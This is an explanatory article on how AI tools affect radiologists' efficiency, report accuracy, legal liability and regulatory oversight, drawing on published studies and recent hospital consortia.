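*Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 48 studies of AI in real clinical work, most of them in radiology. Of the 33 that measured time, 22 reported a saving, and 13 of those savings were statistically significant. Eight found no saving. In the other three, the researchers had radiologists consult the AI after their normal reading, so it could only add time.

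The reviewers then pooled the studies that were similar enough to compare, and found no significant effect in any of three groups:

| | Studies | Effect on time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading CT scans with AI detection | 4 | −0.60 | −2.02 to 0.82 |
| Colonoscopy with AI | 5 | −0.04 | −0.76 to 0.67 |
| Reporting brain bleeds with AI triage | 3 | 0.03 | −0.50 to 0.56 |

The effects are in standard deviations, and a negative number means less time. These results don't establish that AI has no effect. The CT studies disagreed so much that the range for CT runs from a very large time saving to a considerable slowdown. In one study, chest CTs took 5 minutes 28 seconds with AI and 7 minutes 1 second without it. In another, trainees took about a minute longer with AI, though the difference could be due to chance.

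There are good reasons to distrust the favourable results that most studies reported. Wenderott and colleagues rated only one of the 45 non-randomised studies as having a low risk of bias, and more than half of all 48 studies had actual or potential conflicts of interest. Seventeen did not explain how they measured time. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging*, a later review that includes some of the same research, found similar results, with 22 of 31 studies reporting better efficiency, 7 no change and 2 a decline.

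*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study in which AI reduced the average reading time for 18,680 chest X-rays from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. The whole saving came from X-rays the AI classed as normal, which took 10.8 seconds instead of 13.1. When there was a finding, radiologists took 18.6 seconds with AI and 18.4 without it. This suggests that the AI saved time where it gave radiologists a reason to look less. That is a real gain if the AI rarely misses anything, but it adds up to less than 8 hours across all the X-rays.

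Radiologists take longer when they disagree with the AI. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* cites an experiment by Mehrizi and colleagues in which radiologists who correctly overruled wrong advice needed 89 seconds, compared with an average of 79 for all cases. A manager who judges radiologists by speed would penalise them for catching the software's mistakes.

### Drafted reports still need checking

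Software that drafts reports could save more time than software that marks findings, because dictating takes up much of a radiologist's day. At Northwestern, Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported from an AI draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported earlier without one. The average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds, though the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists without the drafts did not get faster over the same period, which makes other explanations for the improvement less likely.

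For every 100 words in a draft, the radiologists typically added, removed or replaced 31 for chest X-rays and 63 for other X-rays. Some of these edits were probably stylistic, but the amount of editing suggests that the radiologists weren't just signing the drafts.

Radiologists later had to correct 17 of the reports written with AI and 16 of those written without it. These counts are weak evidence of accuracy because they leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. In a more convincing blinded review, other radiologists assessed 800 reports without knowing which had started from an AI draft, and found no difference in accuracy. With only 400 reports in each group, however, the review could easily have missed a small rise in serious errors.

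In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found a critical error in 4.6% of the AI's unedited drafts and in 3.0% of reports by other radiologists. If a hospital signed 1,000 such drafts without checking them, about 46 would contain a critical error, compared with about 30 if radiologists had written the reports. At Northwestern's rate, drafts would save about 8 hours on 1,000 X-rays. The comparison is rough because Northwestern used a different system, but a hospital that tried to save much more time by reading drafts faster would probably miss the errors in more of those 46 drafts.

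The benefit also varies between radiologists. In the small study *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, one of three radiologists wrote reports 27% faster with AI drafts. Another was 11% faster and the third was 9% slower, but both differences could be due to chance.

Larger time savings tend to come with weaker evidence. In a test of *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), a model that drafts CT reports, the average time radiologists said they took fell from 26 minutes to 13, but the test did not measure diagnostic accuracy. The review of AI and human interpretation mentioned above also describes a study in which AI drafts cut the reading time for chest X-rays from 34 seconds to 20. That study's corresponding author worked for the company that developed the model.

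A hospital can have a second radiologist check each AI-drafted report. In a Chinese trial, *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists edited AI drafts and a senior radiologist then revised and approved each report. The juniors' reports scored 4.36 for quality with AI and 4.12 without it. This suits hospitals where a senior radiologist already reviews every report, but elsewhere the second reading would use up the time the draft saved.

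### Who answers for a mistake?

The radiologist who signs a report is normally the first to be held responsible for it, along with the hospital that employs her. The maker may also be liable if its product was defective. This reassures neither staff nor managers. In England, senior clinicians asked who would be accountable if the AI contributed to a missed diagnosis, and Ramsay and colleagues report that the training did not address their concerns. Staff were taught that their own interpretation took precedence over the AI's. That makes the responsibility clear but doesn't protect a radiologist who overrules a correct flag.

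Jurors may judge that radiologist harshly. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked American adults to imagine a lawsuit over a missed brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI tool had detected the bleed, about 56% if there was no AI, and 50% if the tool had missed it too. Fewer sided with the patient when they also learned how often the tool's flags were wrong. A hospital that records its tool's false-alarm rate may therefore help its radiologists in court.

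Following the AI offers only limited legal protection. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) found that jurors judging a case about a drug dose were more lenient when the doctor accepted the AI's advice to give standard care. Rejecting advice to depart from standard care gave the doctor no similar protection. Both experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Still, the prospect of such verdicts may add to the pressure to accept doubtful flags.

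Regulators rely on radiologists being willing to disagree with the software. In the US, the FDA authorises each device for a stated use, and nearly all imaging AI is authorised only to assist a doctor. A 2016 law exempts some advisory software from FDA review if doctors can check the basis of its advice for themselves, but the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has more detailed rules on human oversight. Makers of high-risk systems, which include most AI for reading scans, must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override a result. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Providing an override button does little to meet these requirements if the radiologist has ten seconds per X-ray and no other evidence to consult.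 The Act gave makers of medical devices until August 2027 to comply, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing up to a year longer.

### How hospitals share the work

Hospitals are trying to avoid repeating the same work for every tool by using a shared platform, which connects to the PACS once and passes on the results of many products. Eshel says such a platform should combine the tools' outputs and show radiologists only what is relevant. That would reduce logins and duplicate alerts, but somebody has to decide what is irrelevant, and hiding a correct flag would introduce a new diagnostic error. The hospital also depends on one more company.

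A governance committee that reviews every AI tool can save departments some of the work, as long as other parts of the organisation accept its decisions. England's networks held regular national meetings where experienced buyers shared specifications and questions for suppliers. Their trusts still repeated most of the approvals because each had its own rules.

In August 2026, twelve US health systems formed the Diagnostic AI Consortium with Aidoc, which makes several of the triage tools described earlier. The twelve, which include Northwell, Mount Sinai and Northwestern Medicine, together care for nearly 20 million patients a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026). The members and Aidoc have announced that they aim to use AI to make diagnosis safer and faster, and to share what they learn about evidence and governance.

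A group this large could collect enough cases to measure how often a tool misses rare conditions, which a single hospital usually can't do. But Aidoc has an interest in favourable findings, and hospitals that have organised their work around one vendor may be slow to test its competitors. The consortium's evidence would be much more credible if its members also published results for tools they tried and switched off.
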